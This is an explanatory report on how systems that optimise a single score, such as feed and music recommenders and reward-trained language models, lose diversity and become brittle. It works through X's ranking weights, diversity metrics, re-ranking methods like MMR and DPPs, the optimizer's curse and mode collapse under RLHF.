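# Brittleness and low diversity in systems that optimise a single score

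## What single-score systems do and how variety is measured

Many automated systems give each option a single score and choose the one that scores highest. Recommender systems, which pick posts, songs, films or products for each user of a website or app, work this way. Language models trained on a reward are a related case. A separate model or a fixed rule grades their answers during training, and the training makes highly graded answers more likely. Researchers have studied recommender systems for longer, and those studies provide most of the evidence on how choosing the highest-scoring option affects people.

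Critics of recommenders that optimise a single score raise two problems. The first is low diversity, which can mean that the options shown resemble each other or that everyone is shown the same few. The second is brittleness, which means that the option that scored highest last month may be a poor choice once tastes or circumstances change. Both terms are used loosely, and studies that seem to contradict each other have sometimes only measured different things.

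### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X (formerly Twitter) has published unusually large parts of its recommender. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) starts from the finished feed and traces each decision back to the component behind it in the 2025 release. When a user opens For You, X's default feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and models of the user's interests and past interactions find the rest among posts from other accounts. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. The software then scores the remaining posts, filters them again (for spam, for instance), and mixes the ranked posts with advertisements, account suggestions and other modules.

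The scoring step has two parts. A machine-learning model predicts, for each candidate, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on, 15 probabilities in all in the 2025 code. Measured activity of this kind, together with clicks and watch time, goes by the name of engagement. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

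In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined the company's earlier 2023 release and found a standard design of the sort most major platforms use. The model learns the probabilities from records of users' past behaviour, but the company sets the weights, which determine which behaviour the feed rewards.

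For a long time outsiders could see little of this. All 30 weights in the code that Bekavac and Mayer read default to zero, since X keeps the working values elsewhere. That changed in August 2026, when X published a larger release. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, noted that it included the parameters for weighing signals. The figures themselves appear in a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (roughly, "Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). A selection:

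| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Liking the post | 0.5 |
| Reposting it | 1 |
| Replying to it | 5 |
| Copying its link to share | 20 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weight in the last row multiplies the probability that this viewer will report the post. That probability is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the probability of a like, so with a small weight, reports would hardly affect the score. Some readers took the row to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct the misreading.

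Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.005% chance of a report. Using only these three terms, its score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.012, or about 0.088. Post B has a 4% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.02% chance of a report, so its score is 0.02 + 0.10 − 0.047, or about 0.073. A therefore ranks above B, but without the report term B would rank higher, at 0.12 to A's 0.10.

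X then adjusts the scores. According to Antipov, the August 2026 configuration multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author. If the viewer does not follow A's author, A's score drops to 0.066 and B overtakes it. Further posts by an author already in the feed also lose part of their score, and a later step rearranges the feed so that neighbouring posts are less alike. "Single score" therefore slightly simplifies how X works, and probably how most large platforms work, but the weighted sum still largely determines the ranking.

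The general rule is short enough to write in symbols. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, use R(u,i,t) for the score that the system gives item i for user u at time t. The system then shows

K(u,t) = the k items with the highest R(u,i,t), in descending order.

This is top-k selection, with k set to 10 for a list of ten songs or to 1 for the single next video. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score leaves the list unchanged, and a score has meaning only relative to the others. Narayanan made a similar point about the 2023 code, which multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four. The posts' reach could grow by more or less than that factor, depending on the user and the post.

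The score also estimates what a user will do, which may differ from what the user would call worthwhile on reflection. It depends on the weight given to each predicted reaction. According to figures that Bekavac and Mayer cite, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like in 2023; on the August 2026 figures, it counts ten times as much. That change alone could move a post to a different place in the feed, even if its predicted reactions stayed the same.

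After a user sees the list, the company records what they like, what they skip and when they close the app, then uses those records the next time it trains the model. Barlacchi and colleagues built a simulation of this cycle. Each time an active user chooses an item on a simulated day, there is a fixed probability, which the researchers call the adoption rate, that the user picks from the recommender's list of 20. Otherwise the user picks independently from generally popular items, items they have chosen before and a few unfamiliar ones. At the end of every simulated month, the recommender retrains on the recorded choices.

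A feedback loop forms when a system's output shapes the behaviour it next trains on, and retraining can itself narrow the range of items the system recommends. If an item never reaches a user's list and the user never comes across it independently, the user's record contains no trace of it. Narayanan wrote that data matter much more than code, and that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data.

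### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

The idea that personalised selection might cut people off from each other is older than social media. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, a founder of the MIT Media Lab, described a "Daily Me", a newspaper that software would assemble to suit one reader's interests. He thought of it mainly as a convenience.

The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010 and developed the idea in his book *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He worried that search engines and social networks infer what people like from their clicks and searches, then show them more of it without telling them what has been left out. In one of his examples, two people searched Google for "BP". One got investment news about the oil company, and the other got information about the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

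"Echo chamber" is a metaphor from acoustics for a setting where like-minded people strengthen their shared beliefs by repeating them to each other. An echo chamber can form without an algorithm. Someone who follows only accounts that share their politics may well be in one they built themselves, even if they read those accounts in a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first and doesn't rank them by predicted engagement. By contrast, a music app that plays a listener only 1970s jazz has put that listener in a filter bubble, though no political views are involved.

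Authors do not keep to this distinction. Some use the two terms interchangeably. Others reserve "filter bubble" for politics and news, or define it partly by its effect on people's beliefs. Barlacchi and colleagues apply it to shopping and music, where it means a decline in the variety of what a person consumes. A finding about one of these things may not apply to the others, so readers comparing studies need to check which sense each one uses.

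In this report, a filter bubble is a narrow selection of content, on any subject, that personalised filtering produces. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own and have those views reinforced. The definition of a filter bubble does not assume that filter bubbles are common or that they change anyone's mind, which are questions for experiments.

### Variety for one person and variety for the group

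Suppose four people use a music service and each plays only one artist. Ana plays artist A, Ben plays B, Carla plays C and Dev plays D. The service then starts recommending A and B to everyone, and soon all four listeners split their time equally between those two.

Each listener now plays two artists instead of one, so individual diversity, meaning how varied one person's exposure or consumption is, has risen. But artists C and D have lost their entire audience, and the group as a whole now plays two artists instead of four. Collective diversity, meaning how evenly all users' combined consumption is spread over the catalogue, has therefore fallen.

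Both descriptions are correct, so the statement "recommendations increase diversity" is incomplete unless it specifies whose diversity, and whether the researchers counted what people saw or what they chose. For example, a feed might offer items on twenty subjects to someone who opens only the football stories, so that person's consumption would be much less varied than their exposure.

Measured variety also depends on the size of the unit counted. Ten songs by one artist are ten items if researchers count songs, but one if they count artists. Barlacchi and colleagues count artists in their data from the listening-history service Last.fm, although the original records list about 960,000 separate tracks. A listener who moves from an artist's early albums to the late ones would show no change on that count.

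### Measuring unevenness and overlap

The most common measure of concentration in this field is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for the inequality of incomes. It is 0 when all items have equal shares and comes close to 1 when a few items in a large catalogue have almost everything. A higher Gini therefore means less diversity. To calculate it, take the difference in plays between every pair of items, add up the differences, and divide by a quantity that adjusts for the number of items and the average number of plays:

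G = (sum of |wᵢ − wⱼ| over all i and j) ÷ (2 × d² × average w)

Here wᵢ is the number of plays of item i and d is the number of items. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each direction.

A listener who has played four songs 7, 1, 1 and 1 times has an average of 2.5 plays per song. Three pairs of songs differ by 6 and the other pairs do not differ, so the sum is 2 × 3 × 6 = 36. The divisor is 2 × 16 × 2.5 = 80, so G = 36 ÷ 80 = 0.45. If the listener had played each song equally often, every difference would be zero and so would G.

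The result depends heavily on which items the calculation includes. If the catalogue holds ten songs and this listener never played the other six, counting those six as zeros raises the coefficient from 0.45 to 0.78.

Researchers often calculate the Gini coefficient using only the items a person has already consumed, so it measures how evenly the person consumes those items but not how many there are. Someone who plays only one song scores 0, the value for perfect equality, because there is no second song to compare it with. On this measure, they look more diverse than a listener who plays four songs unevenly.

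Barlacchi and colleagues' individual measure has this form, while their collective measure covers the whole catalogue. Under SpectralCF, one of their recommendation algorithms, the average individual Gini on the Last.fm data fell as listeners relied more on recommendations, which appears to show more variety. Yet the number of distinct listeners for each artist barely changed. The researchers reasonably concluded from this second measure that people were dividing their attention differently among artists they already played rather than exploring.

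The Jaccard index measures how similar two people's choices are. It is the number of items both people have consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If one person has played songs a, b and c and another has played b, c and d, they share two songs out of four, so the index is 0.5. It ranges from 0, when two people have nothing in common, to 1, when their sets are identical. Averaging the index over every pair of users measures similarity across the whole group.

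The index ignores play counts, so a song played once counts the same as a song played every day. It also tends to be lower when the catalogue is large. The Amazon purchase data in the same study contain 1,448 items after filtering, and the Last.fm data contain 9,254 artists. Users overlap much more in the Amazon data, which the researchers attribute to the larger and more scattered choice on Last.fm. Comparing the two figures directly would therefore be a poor way to judge which recommender makes people more alike.

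For the four listeners above, assuming that each plays ten songs in each period, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Own artist only | All share A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Artists per listener | 1 | 2 |
| Artists across the group | 4 | 2 |
| Individual Gini, consumed artists only | 0 | 0 |
| Individual Gini, all four artists | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Collective Gini, all four artists | 0 | 0.5 |
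| Average Jaccard index | 0 | 1 |

The third row is the one to be careful with. Each listener has doubled their range and the coefficient has not moved.

### Brittleness

Diversity concerns the range of what people see or consume. A system is brittle if it performs well under the conditions it was fitted to but much worse when those conditions change. These conditions include people's tastes, the items on offer, the mix of users and world events. The t in R(u,i,t) allows for the right score to change even when the item and the user are the same.

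A company might train two music recommenders on December listening and find that people play 80% of the first system's suggestions to the end that month, and 70% of the second's. In January, the figures might fall to 30% and 65%. The first system would be brittle, though anyone who tested both only in December would have chosen it. A third system that scored 40% in both months would be poor but not brittle. Telling these cases apart requires testing under at least two sets of conditions.

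Low diversity can make brittleness worse. If the first system's list had contained only Christmas songs, every suggestion would have gone stale in the same week, whereas only some of the suggestions on a mixed list would have. But one problem can occur without the other. A list of only Bach may suit a listener who has loved his music for forty years, and a playlist that draws on twenty genres can still go stale quickly if every track was chosen because it was a hit last month.

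## How choosing the highest score narrows a list

A recommender can produce a narrow list before it has been retrained on anyone's choices. This can happen even when every prediction is right, because top-k selection picks the k items with the highest individual scores, while people use the list as a whole.

### Ten films for an uncertain mood

Suppose a streaming service has ten places to fill on a viewer's home screen. Tonight the viewer wants a comedy with probability 0.7 and a documentary with probability 0.3, and the service cannot tell which. The viewer likes each film of the right kind with probability 0.5 and never likes one of the wrong kind.

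Each comedy then has a 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 chance of a like, and each documentary has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 chance. If the score is the probability of a like, top-k selection fills all ten places with comedies. The expected number of likes is 10 × 0.35 = 3.5, which is the highest possible for a list of ten.

That average combines comedy evenings, when the viewer likes about five of the ten films, with documentary evenings, when the viewer likes none. The chance that the viewer likes at least one film on the list is therefore 0.7 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or about 0.70. A list with five films of each kind would lower the expected number of likes to 2.5 but raise the chance of at least one to 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97, whatever the viewer's mood.

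| Comedies | Documentaries | Expected likes | Chance of at least one like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.699 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.849 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.1 | 0.922 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.9 | 0.957 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.7 | 0.970 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.969 |

Replacing one comedy with a documentary lowers the expected number of likes by 0.2 and halves the risk of an evening with nothing to watch. That is an excellent trade for someone with time for only one film, because they couldn't watch the other four comedies they would have liked that evening anyway.

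Designers of recommenders often say that a list can become more varied only by including items the user is less likely to want, which they call the accuracy-diversity trade-off. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, trace much of this conflict to the usual measures of accuracy, which count every good item on a list, including those the user won't have time to use.

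In their model, each user wants exactly one type of item. Items of that type have random values, and all others are worth nothing. The researchers look for the list of n items whose best k items have the highest expected total value, where k is the number the user can consume. If k equals n, every item counts, and the best list contains only the type the user is most likely to want, provided values follow the same distribution in every type. If k stays small while the list grows, the best list is a mixture of types.

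The difference comes from diminishing returns. In the film example, the first comedy adds 0.35 to the chance of at least one like. The second adds only 0.175, because it helps only if the first one failed, and a third would add 0.0875. The first documentary adds 0.15, so it should take third place. Filling ten places this way gives six comedies and four documentaries, which does slightly better than the even split. Comedies stay only one or two ahead however long the list becomes, so a list of a hundred would hold 51 comedies and 49 documentaries. Peng and colleagues prove the general result that if the user needs one item, and every item has the same chance of satisfying someone who wants its type, a long list should divide its places almost equally among the types, however unequal the demand.

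Equal shares depend on a film being either a success or a failure. If films differ in how much the viewer enjoys them, adding another comedy may still help, because the viewer might enjoy it more than the others. If enjoyment is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the ideal shares are proportional to the square roots of 0.7 and 0.3, so comedies make up about 60% of a long list. With an exponential distribution, under which very enjoyable films are rare, the ideal share of comedies is exactly 70%. It can be even higher if the viewer enjoys a few films many times more than the typical one. For example, it is about 84% under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2.

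The same model explains why supermarkets give ice cream much more space than milk, even though shoppers want milk more often. Almost any milk satisfies someone who came for milk, but people have particular tastes in ice cream, so the shop needs many kinds to be reasonably sure of pleasing them. A shop that ranked products one at a time by their chance of a sale would put milk first and overlook the need for variety in ice cream.

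Peng and colleagues kept the model simple. Each item belongs to one type, most of the results concern long lists, and the model's users don't enjoy variety for its own sake. Mixed lists do better only because they hedge against uncertainty about what a user wants. If it were certain that a user wanted a comedy, ten comedies would be the right list.

On real data, the relationship between accuracy and diversity is irregular. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) includes tests of a recommender with an adjustable balance between the two. Moving the balance towards accuracy lowered diversity on some datasets, as expected. But on two shopping datasets, Retailrocket and Tmall, accuracy and diversity moved together over part of the range, both falling on one dataset and both rising on the other. So a designer can't assume that more diversity will reduce accuracy, or that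 it won't, without testing the system in question.

### Near-duplicates

A list can be repetitive even when the viewer's mood is certain, because the score R(u,i,t) is calculated for one user and one item and does not depend on the other items on the list.

If five accounts upload the same goal after a football match, a model might give each video a 40% chance of a click from a particular fan. That may be right for each video alone, but once the fan has watched one, the other four are worth almost nothing to them. Top-k selection still counts each at 40%. Because the model predicts from features that similar items share, it gives them similar scores, so near-duplicates tend to reach the top together. X partly addresses this by lowering the scores of further posts by the same author, but that would not help here because the videos come from different accounts.

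An older and more general remedy comes from text search. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a rule called maximal marginal relevance. It builds a list one item at a time, and each time picks the item with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × relevance − λ × similarity to the most similar item already on the list

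Relevance here is the item's ordinary score, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much repetition counts against an item. When λ is 0, the rule is plain top-k selection.

In an example with three videos, A and B are uploads of the same goal, with relevance 0.90 and 0.88 and a similarity of 0.95. C is an interview with the goalkeeper, with relevance 0.70 and a similarity of 0.10 to each of the others. Top-k selection would show A and then B. Under maximal marginal relevance with λ = 0.3, A still comes first. For second place, B scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.331 and C scores 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.46, so C comes second. With λ = 0.1, B would come second, by 0.697 to 0.62. The order switches at a λ of about 0.175, and the formula gives the designer no basis for choosing a value above or below that.

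A determinantal point process (DPP) scores whole sets of items. Picture each item as an arrow. Better items have longer arrows, and similar items have arrows that point in nearly the same direction. Two long arrows at right angles to each other span a large parallelogram, while two that almost coincide span a sliver. For two items with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the squared area is

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

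For the same three videos, A and B get 0.81 × 0.77 × 0.0975, or about 0.06. A and C get about 0.39, and B and C about 0.38. With more than two items, the quantity is the determinant of a table whose entries are qᵢ × qⱼ × sᵢⱼ, which equals the squared volume that the arrows span. One set can therefore get a lower value than another because three of its items overlap slightly, even if no two are close copies.

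A true DPP draws a set at random, with probability proportional to its determinant. In the example, it would choose A and B about 7% of the time, A and C 47%, and B and C 45%. Many systems instead search for the set with the largest determinant. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025) kept the random draw in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, partly because a fixed rule would always give a new user the same first list, so the system would learn less from the clicks.

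### Matching a person's usual proportions

Both formulas penalise similarity without accounting for how much variety a particular person likes. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. A system that maximises accuracy may recommend ten romances to this user, for the same reason that it would recommend only comedies to the earlier viewer. Steck, a researcher at Netflix, proposed "calibrated" lists that reflect the user's interests in their usual proportions, here about seven romances and three action films.

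To compare a list with a user's history, Steck used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another:

KL = sum over genres of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is a genre's share of the user's history, q is its share of the list, and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when the proportions match.

| Romance films | Action films | KL divergence |
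|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.154 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.082 |

The measure penalises too little of a genre more than too much. A list with two action films too few has nearly twice the divergence of one with two too many, and a list with none has an infinite divergence. (In practice, programmers avoid the infinity by blending a little of p into q.) This asymmetry suits calibration, which is mainly meant to stop a person's minor interests from disappearing.

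The system then looks for the list with the highest value of (1 − λ) × total score − λ × KL. Checking every possible list would take too long, so it usually adds one item at a time, as in maximal marginal relevance.

Calibration is easy to explain to users, but seven and three is not always the best split. In Peng and colleagues' model, it is exactly optimal when enjoyment follows an exponential distribution. The earlier viewer, who either likes a film or doesn't, was slightly better off with six and four. A fixed target also doesn't adjust to the occasion. On Spotify, podcasts' share of listening varies with the hour and the day of the week. In *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025) replaced the historical target with one that a model predicts from the time, the device and the user's habits.

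In a live test on Spotify's home page, the new version increased total minutes streamed by 1.28% compared with Steck's method using 90 days of history. The rate at which people played the podcasts they saw rose by 36.6%, and the rate for everything on the page rose by 3.93%. Spotify has used the new version since March 2025. Both versions were calibrated, so the test shows the benefit of a better target but not how much engagement, if any, is lost by using calibration instead of plain top-k selection.

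### What variety costs on live platforms

Some other recent tests do include a version without the diversity step. Facebook Marketplace sorts products into hundreds of categories, such as furniture and cars. In *PCap*, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) limited how many candidates from any one category could reach the ranking stage. Their first version used only two limits, a tighter one for people who did not buy on Marketplace and a looser one for those who did. Compared with no limits, it raised the number of listings people viewed by 0.31%. Clicks hardly changed, conversations between buyers and sellers fell by a statistically insignificant 0.26%, and each request took 8.6 milliseconds longer.

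The researchers then divided users into six groups of roughly equal size by how widely their past clicks ranged over the categories. People with narrow interests got looser limits and people with broad interests got tighter ones. Compared with the first version, this raised views by 0.22%, clicks by 0.23% and visits by 0.17%, and took an extra 0.8 milliseconds. Category diversity beyond the first page of the feed rose by 0.25% for the group with the broadest tastes, but fell by 1.05% for the group with the narrowest and by about a third of a percent on average over the six groups, although Yuan and colleagues present the system as a way to improve diversity. Much of the gain in clicks may therefore have come from showing people with narrow interests more of the categories they already favoured.

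*DEGR* (2026) reports a seven-day test of a new re-ranking system on the home page of JD.com, a Chinese online shop. The system raised the click rate by 1.22% with its diversity constraint and by 0.72% without it, so in that setting the more varied lists drew more clicks.

Pinterest, an app for saving and browsing images, has used diversity-aware ranking for longer. daily.dev's *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* summarises an account by the company's engineers, who introduced a DPP in 2021. When they switched it off in a test, the time people spent fell by over 2% after the first week. In early 2025 they moved to sliding spectrum decomposition. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed this method, described in *Sliding Spectrum Decomposition for Diversified Recommendation*, for people who scroll through a long list of items and never see all of it at once.

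A test on the pass Culture app had very different results. The app belongs to a French government programme that gives young people credit to spend on books, cinema, theatre and other culture, partly to broaden what they try. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the test for ten days with about 400,000 users. One group got the existing recommender. For the second group, a DPP chose 60 items from the 1,000 best candidates, based on both variety and how well each item matched the user. For the third, the DPP chose based on variety alone.

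The click rate was 0.54% in the first group, 0.34% in the second and 0.29% in the third. The programme's own measure of novelty, which awards up to 6.5 points for new categories, venues and the like, rose from 3.13 in the first group to 3.51 in the second and 3.59 in the third. The second group therefore had 12% more novelty but over a third fewer clicks than the first, a poor result by commercial standards. A public programme may value a teenager's first visit to the theatre far more than another click on a manga, but clicks and novelty points do not show whether such visits increased. The loss of clicks also reflects the design, which drew from deep in the candidate list and gave the match little weight, though Ibrahim and colleagues plan to give it more.

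The commercial figures come from the companies' own staff, who have more reason to publish a success than a failure. Even so, the figures are evidence that variety does not always reduce engagement, though the pass Culture result is equally evidence that it sometimes does.

### Why the winner disappoints

So far every score has been correct, but real scores are estimates, and choosing the highest one introduces an error. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this problem for business decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When an analyst estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, that project on average turns out worse than expected. This happens even if the estimates for every project are right on average, because a project is more likely to come first if its estimate happened to be too high.

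Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, all with a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, even though the chosen option is worth zero. This overestimate grows with the number of options, to about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 options, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

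Suppose viewers would finish each of 1,000 films half the time, and a model's estimates of that rate have a standard deviation of five percentage points. The top-ranked film would have an estimated completion rate of about 66%, but viewers would still finish it only 50% of the time. X scores about 1,700 candidates for each feed, so there are many chances for large overestimates. Those candidates differ in true quality, which reduces the gap between estimated and actual values. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their own figures confirmed that this gap shrinks as the true values move further apart. It also shrinks when errors rise and fall together.

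The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to pull each estimate towards a sensible average before comparing them, and to pull harder on the less reliable ones. In the simplest Bayesian version,

adjusted estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Say that true completion rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A new film has an estimate of 80% with an error of 20 points, so w is 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2 and the adjusted figure is 56%. An established film has an estimate of 70% with an error of 5 points, so w is 0.8 and the adjusted figure is 66%. The established film, second on the raw scores, now comes first.

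When all the errors are the same size, the adjustment brings the estimates closer together without changing their order. If the raw scores put a comedy ten points ahead of a documentary and w is 0.5, replacing the comedy with the documentary for variety gives up only five points on average. A list of near-duplicates is also riskier, because a model that overrates one upload of a goal has probably overrated the other four.

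### What people click and what they say they want

Even a score that predicts clicks perfectly can be a poor guide to what people want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets from the engagement-ranked timeline and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension covered the page while it gathered the ranked tweets, so that nobody saw them in advance. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

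Overall, people rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower. The ranked timeline also contained more tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24), and it left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17).

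An advantage of 0.06 is tiny but positive, so the audit does not show that people dislike engagement ranking as a whole. The case against it is strongest for politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one, yet users said they wanted its political selections less.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from each person's answers. They gave a tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. The new timeline was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before. A score that follows people's stated wishes can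 also narrow a list, by removing views they would rather not see. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the timeline contained much less of it and did not shift towards the reader's own side.

These re-ranking results come from a very small pool of posts, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected for engagement. A platform with millions of posts might find civil posts from the other side that people are glad to read. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit recorded each timeline at a single moment.

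Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the same platform, by then renamed X, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring for others or respect for tradition, and used a language model to label the values in the posts available to them. The values in posts from accounts that people followed matched their own fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the algorithm favoured when it chose among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

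People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. Their replies matched their values much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, presumably because people often reply to object. This could explain the mismatch, since X's score gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. However, the evidence on participants' own behaviour comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. Platforms can also include survey answers in the score, and several already do, though people answer surveys far less often than they click.

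### When the highest score is enough

Simply taking the highest score does no harm if the user needs one thing, the score accurately reflects what they want, and they don't tire of the result. Someone searching for a company's telephone number meets all these conditions. They want the right number at the top, and a more varied list would be worse.

In the film example, a service with only one place to fill should show a comedy, because its chance of a like is 0.35 against 0.15. With a single film, the expected number of likes equals the chance of at least one like. The choice changes if the viewer is tired of comedies after watching them four evenings in a row, but a score that takes recent viewing into account can handle this by giving the next comedy a lower value than the last. With ten places, the viewer's uncertain mood matters again, and making the separate scores more accurate cannot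 solve this problem.

Each person's list can also be narrow while the selection across everyone is varied, as with the four listeners who each played a different artist. If a service's top picks for each viewer are ten films from their favourite genre, each list contains only one genre, but together the lists cover every genre that is somebody's favourite.

Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues (2008), in *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems*, counted differences between users' lists as a form of diversity. They combined an accuracy-focused method with one that favours less familiar items, and on three datasets the right mixture improved both accuracy and diversity. Part of the gain in diversity came from recommending different things to different people, which can happen without any single list becoming more varied.

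## Why language models trained on a reward give similar answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and each complete answer has its own probability. Training on a reward changes these probabilities, and the reward plays the same role as the score in a recommender.

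### Training on a reward

Developers first train a model to predict text and then, usually, to imitate examples of good answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes several answers to each question, and a grader gives each answer a numerical score called the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grader is a program that checks, for instance, whether a maths solution ends in the right number, and typically gives a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for the model's answers to the same question, and less likely otherwise.

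The aim is to make the average reward as high as possible. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A with a reward of 1.0 and B with a reward of 0.9. If the model gives A with probability p, its average reward is

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1p

which is highest when p = 1. B is nearly as good as A, but a model with the highest possible average never gives it. If both answers earned 1.0, the average would be 1.0 for every value of p, so a model that always gave A would do exactly as well as one that alternated. In neither case does variety raise the average.

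### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the version that entered reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise becomes

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL is the divergence that Steck used to compare a list with a viewer's history, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the solution:

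new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to one. If A and B both start at 50%, the ratio of A to B after training is exp((1.0 − 0.9) ÷ β). With β = 0.05, that is exp(2), or about 7.4, so A gets 88% and B gets 12%. With β = 0.01, it is exp(10), or about 22,000, and A gets over 99.9%.

How strongly training favours one answer over another depends on the gap between their rewards relative to β, so the scale of the rewards matters, unlike in top-k selection. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β and can turn a mild preference into near certainty.

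If A and B have equal rewards, the exponential factors cancel and the ratio of their probabilities stays where it started, whether that was 50/50 or 99/1. The penalty can therefore preserve the starting model's variety but not add to it.

### How equally good answers disappear

In mode collapse, a model concentrates on a few outputs when others would be as good. According to *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026), an early controlled comparison by Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that variety was maintained during the imitation stage but dropped notably during the RLHF stage that followed. Differences in reward between outputs could explain such a drop, but collapse also occurs when the rewards are equal, which the average reward alone doesn't explain.

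d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, attribute it to a feedback loop. The model learns from answers it has just written. A correct answer that is slightly more common at the start appears more often among them, so training strengthens it more, and it becomes more common still.

Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, so the average reward is 0.5. Training adjusts one number for each answer, its logit, whose exponential is proportional to the answer's probability. Plain gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for B, so A's logit rises faster.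 By the time the model is right 99% of the time, A's share of the correct answers has grown from 60% to 83%.

In the idealised training that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar analyse, GRPO raises the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same percentage, which keeps their ratio the same. But each update uses a small sample, so the ratio drifts by chance, and nothing corrects the drift. An answer with a probability of 1% is absent from a group of 16 samples about 85% of the time, and training cannot strengthen it when it is absent.

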